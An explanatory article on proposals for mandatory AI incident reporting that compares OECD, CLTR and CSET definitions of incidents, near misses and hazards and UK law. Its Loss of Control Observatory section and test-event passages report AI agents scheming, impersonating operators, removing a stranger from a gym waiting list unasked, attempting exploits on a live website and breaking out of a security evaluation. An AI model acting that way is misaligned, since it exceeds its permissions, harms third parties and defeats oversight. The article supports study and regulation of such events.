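# Proposals for mandatory AI incident reporting: near misses, internal events and pre-deployment findings

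## Incidents, near misses and hazards: what the terms mean and why other industries report near misses

AI incident reporting means collecting accounts of events in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system harmed someone or nearly did. The accounts may come from the company that built the system, a business that uses it, employees, victims or members of the public. They usually go to a government agency or into a public database. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long had similar reporting systems.

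Mandatory incident reporting is new for AI. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared nine safety-critical industries in the United States and surveyed the rules for AI. They found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, meaning systems with many uses, such as chatbots. Bills then pending in California and New York have since become law. According to The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), California has since January 2026 required incident reports within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

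Anyone drafting a mandatory incident-reporting rule has to decide whether the duty to report begins when someone has been harmed, when someone nearly has been, or when a developer finds a danger in its own tests before anyone outside has used the system. Three policy papers give different answers: one from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, in 2024; one by Noam Kolt, Markus Anderljung and co-authors, also in 2024, about the companies that train the most capable models; and one from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in January 2025. Much of the disagreement comes from a few terms that not everyone uses in the same way.

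### The OECD's definitions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, published definitions in May 2024 after a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, start from the difference between actual and potential harm. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to harm, whether directly or indirectly. Four kinds of harm count:

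- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The list is broader than it first appears. Health includes psychological harm, and property includes a company's financial losses and damage to its reputation. "Use" includes misuse, whether deliberate or not.

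An AI hazard has the same definition as an AI incident, except that the event "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards because a near miss could have led to an incident. They also count dangerous features of a system's design, training or operating setting.

The word "hazard" therefore covers both events and conditions. If a driverless car swerves late and narrowly misses a pedestrian, that is an event with a date and a place. If an engineer discovers, while the same car sits in a garage, that its software fails to recognise pedestrians at dusk, that is a condition, and it may have existed for months before anyone noticed. This difference matters because a legal deadline has to run from a particular moment. For a near miss, the deadline can run from the event itself. For a condition, it can run only from when somebody notices the condition and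 judges it dangerous enough to matter, and the word "plausibly" gives little help with that judgement.

CSET separates near misses from hazards for AI incident reporting. Wei and Heim use "incident" for both harm events and near misses, and call the underlying conditions "issues". The great majority of incidents in their sense are near misses, which the OECD does not count as incidents, so someone reading a bill quickly could misunderstand what it covers. A statute that borrowed only the OECD's definition of an incident would leave near misses out, perhaps without its drafters intending it.

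### Whether harm occurred, and where the event took place

An AI system can cause harm before it is released, and a product that has been on sale for years can still have a near miss every day. "Development" is the first cause on the OECD's list, and Perset and Aranda note that a company that trains a model on proprietary material may infringe copyright before the model is in wide use. People often treat "no harm yet" and "not yet released" as the same thing because the victims who come to mind are users, who normally arrive after release.

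There are two questions here, and a reporting rule has to answer both.

| | After release, outside the developer | Before release, or inside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm occurred** | A chatbot gives a customer bad medical advice and the customer falls ill | A developer infringes copyright while training a model |
| **No harm occurred** | A driverless car narrowly misses a pedestrian | Testers find that an unreleased model can break into computer systems |

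The right-hand column combines being internal with happening before release, but an event can have one feature without the other. If a developer's staff use a model that is already on sale and it wipes an internal server, the event is internal but happens after release. If an outside firm tests an unreleased model and the model interferes with a third party's computer, the event happens before release but is not internal.

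Events in the bottom right-hand cell are the hardest for any reporting system to capture. They have no victim to complain, and only the company's employees and contractors know about them, so journalists don't notice them. Existing public collections, including the best known, the AI Incident Database, depend on submissions from volunteers. Wei and Heim observe that most of that database's top contributors come from civil society and that such databases often lack the information needed to learn from an event. Better funding would not solve this for events inside a laboratory, because someone on the inside has to report them, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

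### Why aviation and medicine collect near misses

Near misses are common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. That implies about four or five harmless events for each harmful one, but they also cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm events. Part of the gap may arise because the study counts only the incidents staff reported, while the other figure is an estimate of how many occurred. On either figure, an investigator who waits for serious injuries has very few cases to study. Nobody knows the ratio for AI, and Wei and Heim offer the comparison only on the condition that AI resembles healthcare and other industries in this respect.

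However frequent near misses are, they are worth collecting only if they tell us something about accidents. The usual reason to think they do is that the two share causes. If a controller mistakenly clears two aircraft to the same altitude, timing determines whether they collide or pass half a mile apart, but the controller's mistake is the same. If the airline and the regulator find out why the controller made it, they can prevent a later collision. Wei and Heim cite industrial safety research which found that reducing near misses can also reduce harm events.

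A near-miss report may also identify a safeguard that worked, while an accident report can list only the defences that failed. If one of the pilots overheard the other's clearance on the radio and queried it, the report shows that a shared radio frequency is worth keeping. If the aircraft missed each other by luck, that is also worth knowing, because nothing will stop the next pair from colliding.

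#### Who has to report, and who chooses to

In the industries that Wei and Heim examined, compulsory reporting generally applies to serious harm. American hospitals must tell state agencies about severe incidents, airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and makers of medical devices must report malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration. Near-miss systems tend to be voluntary. One exception is Britain's Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 2013, which oblige employers to report a fixed list of "dangerous occurrences", such as the collapse of lifting equipment, even when nobody is hurt. Near-miss reporting can therefore be made compulsory, but the British law relies on a list of physical events that a site manager can recognise on sight.

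The standard example of voluntary reporting is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Because the FAA regulates airlines and pilots and can punish them, it handed the running of the system to NASA, which has no power over either. A pilot who has made or seen a mistake can send a report to NASA, which removes the details that would identify the reporter. The FAA may not use the report in enforcement, with certain exceptions. The reports have led to warnings about hazards, some of which no other source had identified. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, an average of more than 40,000 a year.

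Wei and Heim attribute its success to those guarantees and to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design. The guarantees are not enough by themselves. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a close copy, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, and also had NASA run it. Only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies took part, and some later left because they thought it ineffective.

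AI developers look more like the railroads than the airlines. They compete hard and have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data. The industry also has few labour unions, which help administer some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes. Wei and Heim leave open whether the aviation model would suit AI. If it would not, that is an indirect argument for compulsory reporting. It rests on the likely failure of voluntary reporting, because the record of compulsory near-miss reporting is much thinner.

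#### What goes wrong with reporting systems

A regulator may want reports in order to learn from them or to hold somebody responsible. These aims conflict, because a company that expects a fine will report as little as it can. Wei and Heim find that systems serving both aims are rare, and suggest that a government which wants both may need separate systems. They report a consensus in the literature that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near misses, given that no one was hurt. A compulsory system can follow that principle, but it still has to penalise companies that fail to report, and it needs some way to detect them.

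It also needs a definition that companies cannot argue their way around. When the American road safety regulator was unclear about which documents on defects it wanted, car manufacturers denied that the problems were related to safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the same fault. Some US states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies then did not report cases in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap. Near misses need a more precise definition than these cases, where something had plainly gone wrong, because a company can always say that a near miss would have caused no harm.

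Requiring reports of everything would also be a mistake. Carl Macrae, who studies safety in aviation and healthcare, argued in *The Problem with Incident Reporting* (2016) that hospitals had adopted incident reporting but come to count reports instead of learning from them. The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. If a ward files twice as many reports this year as last, its patients may be in more danger, or its nurses may have become more willing to report. Wei and Heim say that a report is useful only if somebody investigates the event, classifies and analyses it, changes something and then checks that the change worked. They judge this cycle to be immature in AI. An agency that received thousands of AI near-miss reports a month but had the staff to read only a few dozen would, like the hospitals, be collecting reports without learning from them, and at greater expense.

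### Four test events

Three real events and one invented one show how much turns on the two questions of harm and place.

In March 2023 the newspaper La Libre reported the suicide of a Belgian father of two who had spent six weeks talking with Eliza, a chatbot from the company Chai Research. Chat logs reviewed by the newspaper show the chatbot encouraging him when he voiced suicidal thoughts, according to The Markup's *In AI We Don't Trust* (2023). His widow is convinced that without the chatbot he would still be alive, Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* reports. The entry *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023) in the OECD's online incident monitor records the death as a direct result of the system's use.

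CSET describes a hypothetical case in which a driverless car runs a stop sign at an empty junction. Nobody is hurt, but the same fault at a busier hour could have killed a cyclist.

In October 2026, AI agents in a test run by Trajectory Labs, a firm that evaluates AI models, strayed onto the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and tried to exploit it. Epoch AI describes three such events in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* and reports that the agents reached no private data. Both organisations published accounts on the same day, and Neely (2026) stresses in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that no regulator had required either to do so.

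On 5 December 2026, the AI developers Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. They had already told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They say they reported to the government promptly, but they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so the public cannot tell how much time passed between discovery and report.

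## The Centre for Long-Term Resilience on the UK's reporting gap (2024)

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) released its proposal shortly before the July 2024 general election, and Verdict reported that it hoped to influence the next government. CLTR aimed the proposal at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for AI. Shaffer Shane argues in *AI incident reporting* that the government should learn about new kinds of AI harm through an official process, not from the news.

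The Centre's paper cites more than 10,000 safety incidents that news outlets had recorded in deployed AI systems since 2014, or roughly 1,000 a year worldwide. The American aviation reporting system alone has averaged more than 40,000 reports a year. The two figures measure different things, since pilots also report mistakes that hurt nobody, but the comparison suggests that news outlets report only a small share of what goes wrong with AI.

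The gap comes partly from how Britain regulates AI. A House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate explains that the country has no AI-specific legislation and that existing laws and regulators cover AI in the settings where it is used. A medical regulator may hear about a faulty diagnostic tool. But if a general-purpose model fails in the same way in hospitals, schools and banks, each regulator sees at most the failures in its own sector, and none has the job of combining them.

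### Four blind spots and three steps

Shaffer Shane proposes three uses for reports. DSIT could monitor how AI causes safety risks in practice and adjust its rules. It could coordinate the response to a major incident and then investigate the causes, so that other sectors can learn from the incident. It could also pass early warnings of larger harms to the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), the government body that tests advanced models, and to the Central AI Risk Function, which coordinates government work on AI risks.

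These uses call for different reports. To coordinate a response, officials need to hear quickly about a few serious events. For early warning, they need to hear about many minor or harmless events, because reports of a large harm come too late to prevent it.

According to Shaffer Shane, DSIT would lack sight of four kinds of incident in particular:

- failures in highly capable foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many products run, including bias and "misaligned agents", which act against people's intentions
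- failures in the government's own use of AI, such as wrongly stopping somebody's benefits or misgrading an exam
- misuse, including detected use in disinformation campaigns or in the development of biological weapons
- harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists

The entry on misuse covers more than realised harm. If a developer catches a customer using its model to work on a biological weapon and closes the account before anyone is hurt, the event is a near miss, but Shaffer Shane still counts it as an incident that may need an urgent response. His executive summary doesn't define an incident or use the term "near miss", so one can say only that his proposal could cover near misses.

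The steps he recommends are modest by comparison. DSIT should create a system for the government to report incidents in its own use of AI in public services. He calls this "low-hanging fruit", and DSIT could do it by extending the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish details of the algorithmic tools they use. DSIT should also ask regulators and experts where the most worrying gaps are. Finally, it should build its own capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly with a pilot database that starts with the most urgent gap and eventually includes all the reports British regulators collect.

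The 2024 proposal would require only government bodies to report, not developers, and the summary does not call for a statute to enforce this. "Mandatory reporting" is therefore a poor description of the proposal, although people often group it with others that fit the description.

There is a reasonable case for starting this way, because ministers can instruct their own departments without waiting for Parliament, and officials who have run a reporting system will have a better idea of what to ask of companies. But this step removes only one of the four blind spots. A benefits office can report that its software cut off the wrong people, but not that somebody in another city asked a chatbot for help with a pathogen, because only the developer can see that conversation. Shaffer Shane leaves this problem for the consultation, which is meant to work out what "stakeholders and incentives" a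 functioning regime would need.

CLTR had gone further in August 2023, when it published a briefing with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security calling for a reporting and information-sharing regime between AI developers and regulators. The campaign group PauseAI UK (2026) later reminded Parliament of this call.

### The 2024 proposal and the four test events

Shaffer Shane himself mentions only one of the test events, the suicide of a Belgian man after weeks of talking with the chatbot Eliza, which he gives as an example of harm from AI companions. He clearly counts it as an incident. But the public learned of it from a newspaper, and under his three steps they would learn of the next one the same way. If the man had lived in Britain, officials could have added his death to the pilot database after reading about it, but Chai Research, the company behind the chatbot, would not have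 had to report it to them.

In CSET's example, a driverless car runs a stop sign at an empty junction. The car is a deployed system and harms nobody. The event fits none of the four blind spots, though reports of such events could serve as the early warnings that Shaffer Shane wants. If a transport regulator collected these reports, DSIT's database might eventually receive them. Otherwise the event would go unrecorded, because nobody was at the junction to tell a journalist.

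The agents that strayed from Trajectory Labs' test onto Epoch AI's website look very much like misaligned agents. It is unclear whether they count, because they were taking part in a test and Shaffer Shane's 10,000 incidents all come from deployed systems. Either way, neither organisation would have had to report.

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found are the furthest from what the 2024 proposal covers, because the models were unreleased and had neither been misused nor malfunctioned. Yet it is hard to think of a better early warning of larger harm. Under the proposal, the two companies could have told the US government and left the UK government to learn of the weaknesses from the announcement.

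### A duty on companies (2025)

By September 2025 CLTR wanted the law to bind companies as well. According to TIME, Shaffer Shane wrote a second report, on AI emergencies, with 34 proposals that CLTR hoped the government would include in its long-delayed AI bill. One would require AI companies to report serious AI security incidents to the government. Gevao writes in *Preparing for AI Emergencies* that this is meant to allow a rapid response. In a crisis, ministers would also have emergency powers to demand information from the companies, give them orders and limit access to their models where necessary.

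CLTR argued that existing safeguards relied heavily on voluntary commitments, which it called "imperfect and fragile", and that ministers lacked the powers to intervene in a crisis. Shaffer Shane told TIME that officials who needed action within hours might try to use powers from laws written decades earlier and find that they had no effect.

His reasoning also started from the political concession that Britain would not regulate the models themselves, and that companies would release more dangerous models more widely than was ideal. He concluded that the government should prepare for the consequences. This helps explain why CLTR could ask for compulsory reporting while leaving companies to decide whether to build or release a model.

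The new duty covers more organisations than the 2024 proposal, but perhaps fewer events. A rule meant to trigger an emergency response naturally focuses on grave events that are still happening, so it may leave out a harmless malfunction from last month that engineers could learn from. To support the monitoring and early warning that interested CLTR in 2024, the duty would need a lower threshold than "serious".

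Dangers that a developer discovers before release might reach the government by a different route. Under the heading of anticipation, CLTR wants the government to secure access to information about threats from frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The cryptographic findings fit that description well, and nobody would have to call them an incident. Much depends on what "access" means, because if officials may only ask questions, they must already suspect a danger before they can ask about it.

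### The Loss of Control Observatory

In the meantime, CLTR began to collect incidents itself through its Loss of Control Observatory, which started monitoring in November 2025 and is funded by the government's AI Security Institute. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), the observatory looks for clear evidence of scheming or related behaviour. Scheming here means that an AI system evades human oversight to reach its goals.

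The observatory relies on people who post their experiences on the social network X. Most of the 2026 cases come from software developers who use AI at work. In some, an AI system pretended to be its own human operator, or imitated the user's writing style to give itself permission to act. In one Australian case, a personal AI agent called OpenClaw removed a gym member from the waiting list for a morning class so that its user could have the place, without the user's knowledge. The agent later apologised but could not restore the other person's position.

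This use of "incident" is wider than the OECD's because it depends on how the system behaved, not on whether anyone was harmed. The observatory stresses that most of its cases caused no significant real-world harm. Many would be near misses or hazards in the OECD's terms. But the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its online monitor, labels the whole batch an AI incident, citing "multiple realized harms". If the same events can be classed either way, a legal duty that depends on the distinction will produce disputes.

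The observatory counted 306 incidents in July 2026. An unsigned summary, *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, reports a 93.67% increase from June, which implies 158 incidents that month.

These counts can't show whether a given task had become more likely to go wrong, because nobody knows how many tasks people gave to AI agents in either month. People may also have become more willing to report, as with the hospital ward whose reports doubled.

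June was also probably a slightly quiet month, which makes the jump to July look steeper than the trend. The observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 when it released the July figures in August. Even if it had already recorded as many incidents in August as in July, the first five months of the year would average about 166 each.

CLTR responds that the figures probably understate the problem, because the observatory can record an incident only after somebody has noticed it, recognised that it matters and described it in public. That is surely right about the total, but the trend is still uncertain because the share of incidents that people post may have changed. The observatory also reports that a growing proportion of its cases are more severe, judged by the degree of deception or misalignment. This is better evidence of a real change, because a proportion does not depend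 on the number of users in the same way, though users may also have become more selective about what they post.

Shaffer Shane draws a more limited conclusion that does not depend on a rate. The observatory's cases show misaligned behaviour in ordinary use, whereas some people, he says, believed it happened only in tests. A modest number of well-documented examples is enough to refute that belief.

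The method cannot detect incidents that are visible only inside a company. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out during a security evaluation. No member of the public could have posted about this before OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July 2026.

The July figures were accompanied by a call for a law requiring AI companies to monitor and report serious loss-of-control incidents. Requiring monitoring improves on a duty only to report, which gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. But "serious" is ambiguous. If it refers to damage, the duty would miss most of what the observatory collects. Under the observatory's own scale, a company would have to report a gravely deceptive act that somebody stopped in time, so the law would cover near misses without using the term.

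### What UK law requires

The AI bill that CLTR was counting on in 2025 has not appeared. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. But according to the House of Lords Library, Liz Kendall, then the responsible minister, told a parliamentary committee in December 2025 that she was thinking about specific areas and not "a big all-encompassing bill".

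Attention has moved to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers providers of essential services and certain digital and managed services. PauseAI UK objected in January 2026 that an incident's significance under the bill depends on its effects, such as how many users it disrupts and for how long. An AI system in a power grid could fail in a new way, cause only a brief interruption and be mistaken for an ordinary fault, and the same model could then fail elsewhere. The group also complained that no incident data would go to the AI Security Institute.

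It proposed that a failure of a machine-learning system should count towards significance if the sector had not seen it before, even if somebody had "mitigated or prevented" the impact. Ben Spencer, a Conservative shadow minister, moved an amendment in those words on 5 February 2026 (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). This near-miss rule depends on whether a failure is new, which may be easier to judge than how much harm it might have done. An operator would still need to know what had already gone wrong at its competitors. PauseAI UK expects regulators to keep a shared register for that purpose, and wants operators to report when in doubt. The duty would fall on the hospital or utility that runs the system, not on the developer that trained it.

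In October 2026 the Cabinet Office promised, in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), to use the bill's regime to consider how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government tabled an amendment on 19 October to help it understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them recurring. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry were to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads a new clause from the same month far more broadly, as a power to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

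None of this is yet in force. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the bill as going through Parliament. At the end of November 2026, no UK law required the developer of a general-purpose model to report an AI incident as such, let alone a near miss, although some regulators collect reports that happen to involve AI, as Shaffer Shane acknowledged in 2024. Even after the bill passes, any AI reporting duty that depends on the promised secondary legislation will not apply until that legislation is made.

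## CSET's template for mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses (2025)

CLTR's 2024 proposal did not require companies to report incidents. In the United States, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase had already argued for such a requirement in a March 2024 paper for Georgetown's CSET, and in January 2025 they extended their proposal to near misses.

### The case for compulsion

Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, would have the federal government set minimum requirements for three kinds of report:

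- mandatory reports, which the law requires from organisations
- voluntary reports, which organisations and individuals may send about events the law does not cover
- citizen reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs

Every report would go to a body independent of the company involved. At the time, only two databases were meant to cover all kinds of AI harm, and they classified harms so differently that researchers could not easily combine the data.

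The evidence that reporting has to be compulsory comes mostly from hospitals and cars. Between 1998 and 2003, New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events in hospitals. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals and runs a voluntary national reporting system, recorded 176 from the state over a similar period. The ratio, about 63 to 1, probably overstates the effect of the law, because the Joint Commission asks only about events that cause death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, and New York's count appears to be broader.

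The federal road safety regulator investigated 42 car crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems between 2016 and 2021. In 2021 it ordered manufacturers to report such crashes, and it recorded 522 in the next two years. These figures have a similar weakness, because a report is easier to produce than an investigation and more cars with these systems were on the road by then. Even so, a voluntary scheme seems very unlikely to have produced nearly as many reports.

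The 2024 paper did not settle what companies would have to report. It speaks of "covered incidents" and leaves their definition to later work.

### The report form

In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) set out what a mandatory report should contain. They drew on four AI incident databases, several frameworks for classifying AI systems and harms, and seven reporting systems from transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. None of the AI sources had every field they wanted. The systems from other industries covered near misses and the safeguards in place when something went wrong more thoroughly, so the template includes both.

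| Field | What the report records |
|---|---|
| Type of event | Incident or near miss |
| Type of harm | Physical, environmental, economic, reputational, psychological, or harm to rights or the public interest |
| Mechanism of harm | Technical factors, such as malfunctions, and other factors, such as misuse |
| Severity | How acute, widespread, lasting and frequent the harm was, whom it hit hardest, whether anyone can put it right, and whether those affected could opt out |
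| Technical information | Documents describing the system, the model and its training data |
| Context | Purpose, sector, dates, location, reporter and existing safeguards |
| People and organisations | The system's provider, operator and deployer, and those affected |
| Response | What the organisation did afterwards |
| Ethical impact | An assessment using a UNESCO or OECD tool |

The technical documents would add the most to what the public databases hold, since newspapers can rarely find out how a company trained or tested its model. Members of the public would fill in a shorter form.

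The severity questions are poorly suited to near misses. They cover how acutely the harm affected people and for how long, which reporters can only guess after a near miss. For example, a car that runs a stop sign without hitting anything could have dented a bumper or killed several people. Unless the form specifies whether to describe the most likely outcome or the worst one, two companies could give very different answers about the same event.

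Dixon and Frase also want an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which looks for the causes of American plane crashes and other transport accidents. The agency could find out how far a user trusted the system, why a safeguard failed and how many other people the fault affected. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them, which Wei and Heim think is one reason companies cooperate with it. In 2024 Dixon and Frase suggested an equivalent of the flight recorder, which would save a snapshot of the model's technical data during an incident. Without one, an investigator who arrives a month later may find that the developer has replaced the model.

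### Why near misses are in and hazards are out

The brief's argument about scope runs as follows:

1. A near miss has the same characteristics as an incident apart from its outcome, so a law that requires reports of incidents should also require reports of near misses.
2. A hazard is an unsafe condition that has not yet led to an event. It is less urgent than harm that happened or almost happened, and voluntary reporting suits it better.
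3. Reports of wider issues and risks would swamp the system, so the mandatory regime should leave them out.

#### Do near misses call for compulsion?

Dixon and Frase take their account of near misses from medicine, citing Leape and Abookire's *WHO Draft Guidelines for Adverse Event Reporting and Learning Systems* (2005). Leape and Abookire caution that near misses and injuries are "assumed (though not proven)" to share causes. The assumption is probably more likely to hold for software than for surgeons, because every car in a fleet may run the same code, while two surgeons may make the same slip for different reasons.

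Even if near misses and incidents share causes, it doesn't follow that the law should require anyone to report near misses. Leape and Abookire found that in healthcare, too, mandatory reporting was usually limited to serious events. Dutch hospitals, for example, had to report deaths and permanent impairments, while other reports were voluntary.

Dixon and Frase's figures are inconclusive because they count injuries and crashes, which are harder to conceal than near misses. A duty to report near misses therefore needs either inspections or a reason for companies to cooperate, such as protection from penalties, but the brief recommends neither.

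Other proposals differ on what should be mandatory. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from an American advocacy group published in the same month as the CSET brief, proposed an entirely voluntary national reporting hub. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit organisation, suggested requiring reports of deaths, disruption to critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, while leaving the reporting of near misses voluntary.

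The same article quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who warned that reports could expose companies to lawsuits. Jeanmarie replied that a company that reports incidents and acts on them can show a court that it took reasonable care. That is a good answer for a company that fixed the fault, but one that reported a near miss and did nothing has given the plaintiff evidence against it.

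#### Is a failed safety test an event or a condition?

The brief distinguishes near misses from hazards more clearly in its discussion than in its definitions. Both definitions begin with "An event, circumstance, or series of events", but a near miss "could have" led to harm, while a hazard "could plausibly" lead to it. In the discussion, hazards are conditions that have not resulted in an event. In the appendix, harm is imminent in a near miss and only reasonably probable in a hazard.

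These tests can give conflicting results. Suppose a developer evaluates an unreleased model in a sealed test network, and the model breaks into a server it was told to leave alone. The break-in is an event because it happened at a particular time, but the model's tendency to do such things is a condition that existed before the evaluation and will remain after it. If the server was a dummy, harm was not imminent. But one could also say that the sealed network intercepted the harm, which would make the break-in a near miss.

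Car makers can more easily distinguish defects found in testing from near misses. An airbag that fails to open in a crash test is a defect, while a test car that leaves the track and crosses a public road is a near miss. A regulator could apply the same rule to AI and require a report whenever a system gets past the limits its testers set. Dixon and Frase do not propose this rule, and under their wording a developer could call almost any failed test a hazard and not report it.

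### Would there be too many reports?

Dixon and Frase exclude wider issues and risks for fear of overload, but the same concern applies to near misses. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) estimated that healthcare has 7 to 100 times as many near misses as adverse events. According to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), the AI Incident Database added 279 incidents in roughly the first nine months of 2025. The same ratios would imply about 2,000 to 28,000 near misses over that period. The American aviation reporting system handles more than that in a year. But the database contains mainly incidents that journalists noticed, and a legal duty to report would bring in many that they missed.

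Dixon and Frase's definition of a near miss also sets no minimum severity. Leape and Abookire define one as a "serious error or mishap" and say that reports of every error might be overwhelming, but Dixon and Frase drop the word "serious". If a chatbot refuses a request to write malicious software, a safeguard has arguably intercepted a harm, and on a literal reading the developer would have to report every such refusal. Dixon and Frase almost certainly didn't intend this, but a company's lawyers will want a written exception.

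One reply is to vary the reporting requirements by type of event. *AI Incident Collection*, an earlier explainer by Frase and Dixon, recommended several triggers for reporting, each with its own criteria and timetable. A robot vacuum cleaner stuck on the stairs would not need to be reported, but a death might require a short report immediately and an analysis of the causes later.

They also describe how a simple trigger can fail. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and criminals found ways to move money without triggering a report. A later law also required banks to report suspicious activity. These reports were messier but much better at revealing new kinds of crime. An AI rule that required reports only above, say, a million dollars of expected damage would invite similar evasion.

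Another reply is that regulators can start with a broad scope. CSET expects them to refine it once they have more data, and its proposed multiple-choice fields would make reports quicker to sort.

These are sensible answers, but they weaken the case for leaving hazards out. If separate triggers can keep the number of near-miss reports manageable, they could do the same for reports of the most serious hazards. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a reporting hub that would use the OECD's definitions of both incident and hazard and cover dangerous capabilities.

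### Events inside a developer

On paper, the CSET regime covers events inside companies, because it keeps the word "development" from the OECD's definition of an incident and also uses it in the definition of a near miss.

The form seems designed for events involving deployed systems. It has fields for the sector in which the organisation deployed the system, the city where the event took place and the people affected. An unreleased model has no deployment sector and may have affected nobody. Its system description may not exist yet either, because developers usually publish that when they release the system. The 2024 paper excluded companies' internal records, such as lists of software bugs, because it covered only reports to outside bodies. Neither paper explains when a company should report an entry in such a record to the government.

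The brief is more definite about dangerous capabilities. Its appendix lists easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among "hypothetical risks", which it excludes from mandatory reporting. A developer whose tests showed that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen would apparently not have to report this until somebody used the model to try. This is the reverse of Jeanmarie's division, and Kolt, Anderljung and their co-authors also want developers to report such findings.

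### The four test events

The death of the Belgian man who had talked with Eliza is an incident under the brief's definition, which includes indirect harm to health. It is less clear who would have to report it. Dixon and Frase place the duty on "relevant AI actors", and in 2024 they adopted UNESCO's definition of that term, which covers everyone from programmers to end users. Chai Research may have had no way of knowing that a user had died. A citizen report from his widow could have alerted an agency before any newspaper did.

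The brief's example of a near miss is a driverless car running a stop sign at an empty junction, which the company would have to report. If an engineer found the software fault before any car had run a stop sign, the fault would count as a hazard, and the company would not have to report it unless a car later ran one.

The attempt by Trajectory Labs' agents to exploit Epoch AI's website looks like a near miss, even though it began in a test. If the attempt broke a law that protects property or rights, it might be an incident. The form would record Trajectory Labs, Epoch AI and the model's developer, but it doesn't specify which of them must submit it.

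The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found would probably fall outside the mandatory regime. Nothing malfunctioned, no harm was imminent, and the weaknesses were in the mathematics before anyone used a model to look for them. They fit the brief's idea of a hazard, for which it recommends voluntary reporting, and the two companies told the US government about them without any such law. The near-miss category would become too broad if it treated withholding their methods as intercepting a harm, because it would then cover any harmful information that was successfully kept secret.

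### What a law would still have to settle

The brief is a template for regulators to adapt, and it leaves the hardest choices to them. It lists seven factors that bear on severity but sets no threshold, and says that a severity scale needs further work. It sets no deadline, although the 2024 paper described American rules that give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident and banks 36 hours. Reports could go to a government agency, a professional association or some other oversight body. The template explicitly requires companies to report near misses, which neither of CLTR's proposals states outright, but regulators would have to fill in these details before a company could break the rule.

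CSET returned to the subject in October 2025, when Mia Hoffmann wrote that a mandatory reporting regime "should be a priority". She had studied more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database and then checked her categories against a random sample of 200. In 48 of the sampled cases, too little was known about the system for her to tell whether somebody had built it to do harm or misused an ordinary one. The technical documents that Dixon and Frase ask for could answer that question in many such cases.

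Hoffmann sorts harm into six mechanisms. Three are intentional: systems built to harm, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are failures of the AI, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where people use it. Her scheme would improve Dixon and Frase's form. They separate technical from other factors partly to distinguish intentional from unintentional harm, but they group deliberate data poisoning with malfunctions and deliberate abuse with weak governance.

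Integration harm is difficult to capture in any incident report. Chicago's police installed a gunfire detection system that sent officers out about 70 times a day. An evaluation published in 2024 found that officers had become slower to reach people who called 911. These delays count as harm, but no single day clearly called for a report. A periodic audit is more likely to find such a problem.

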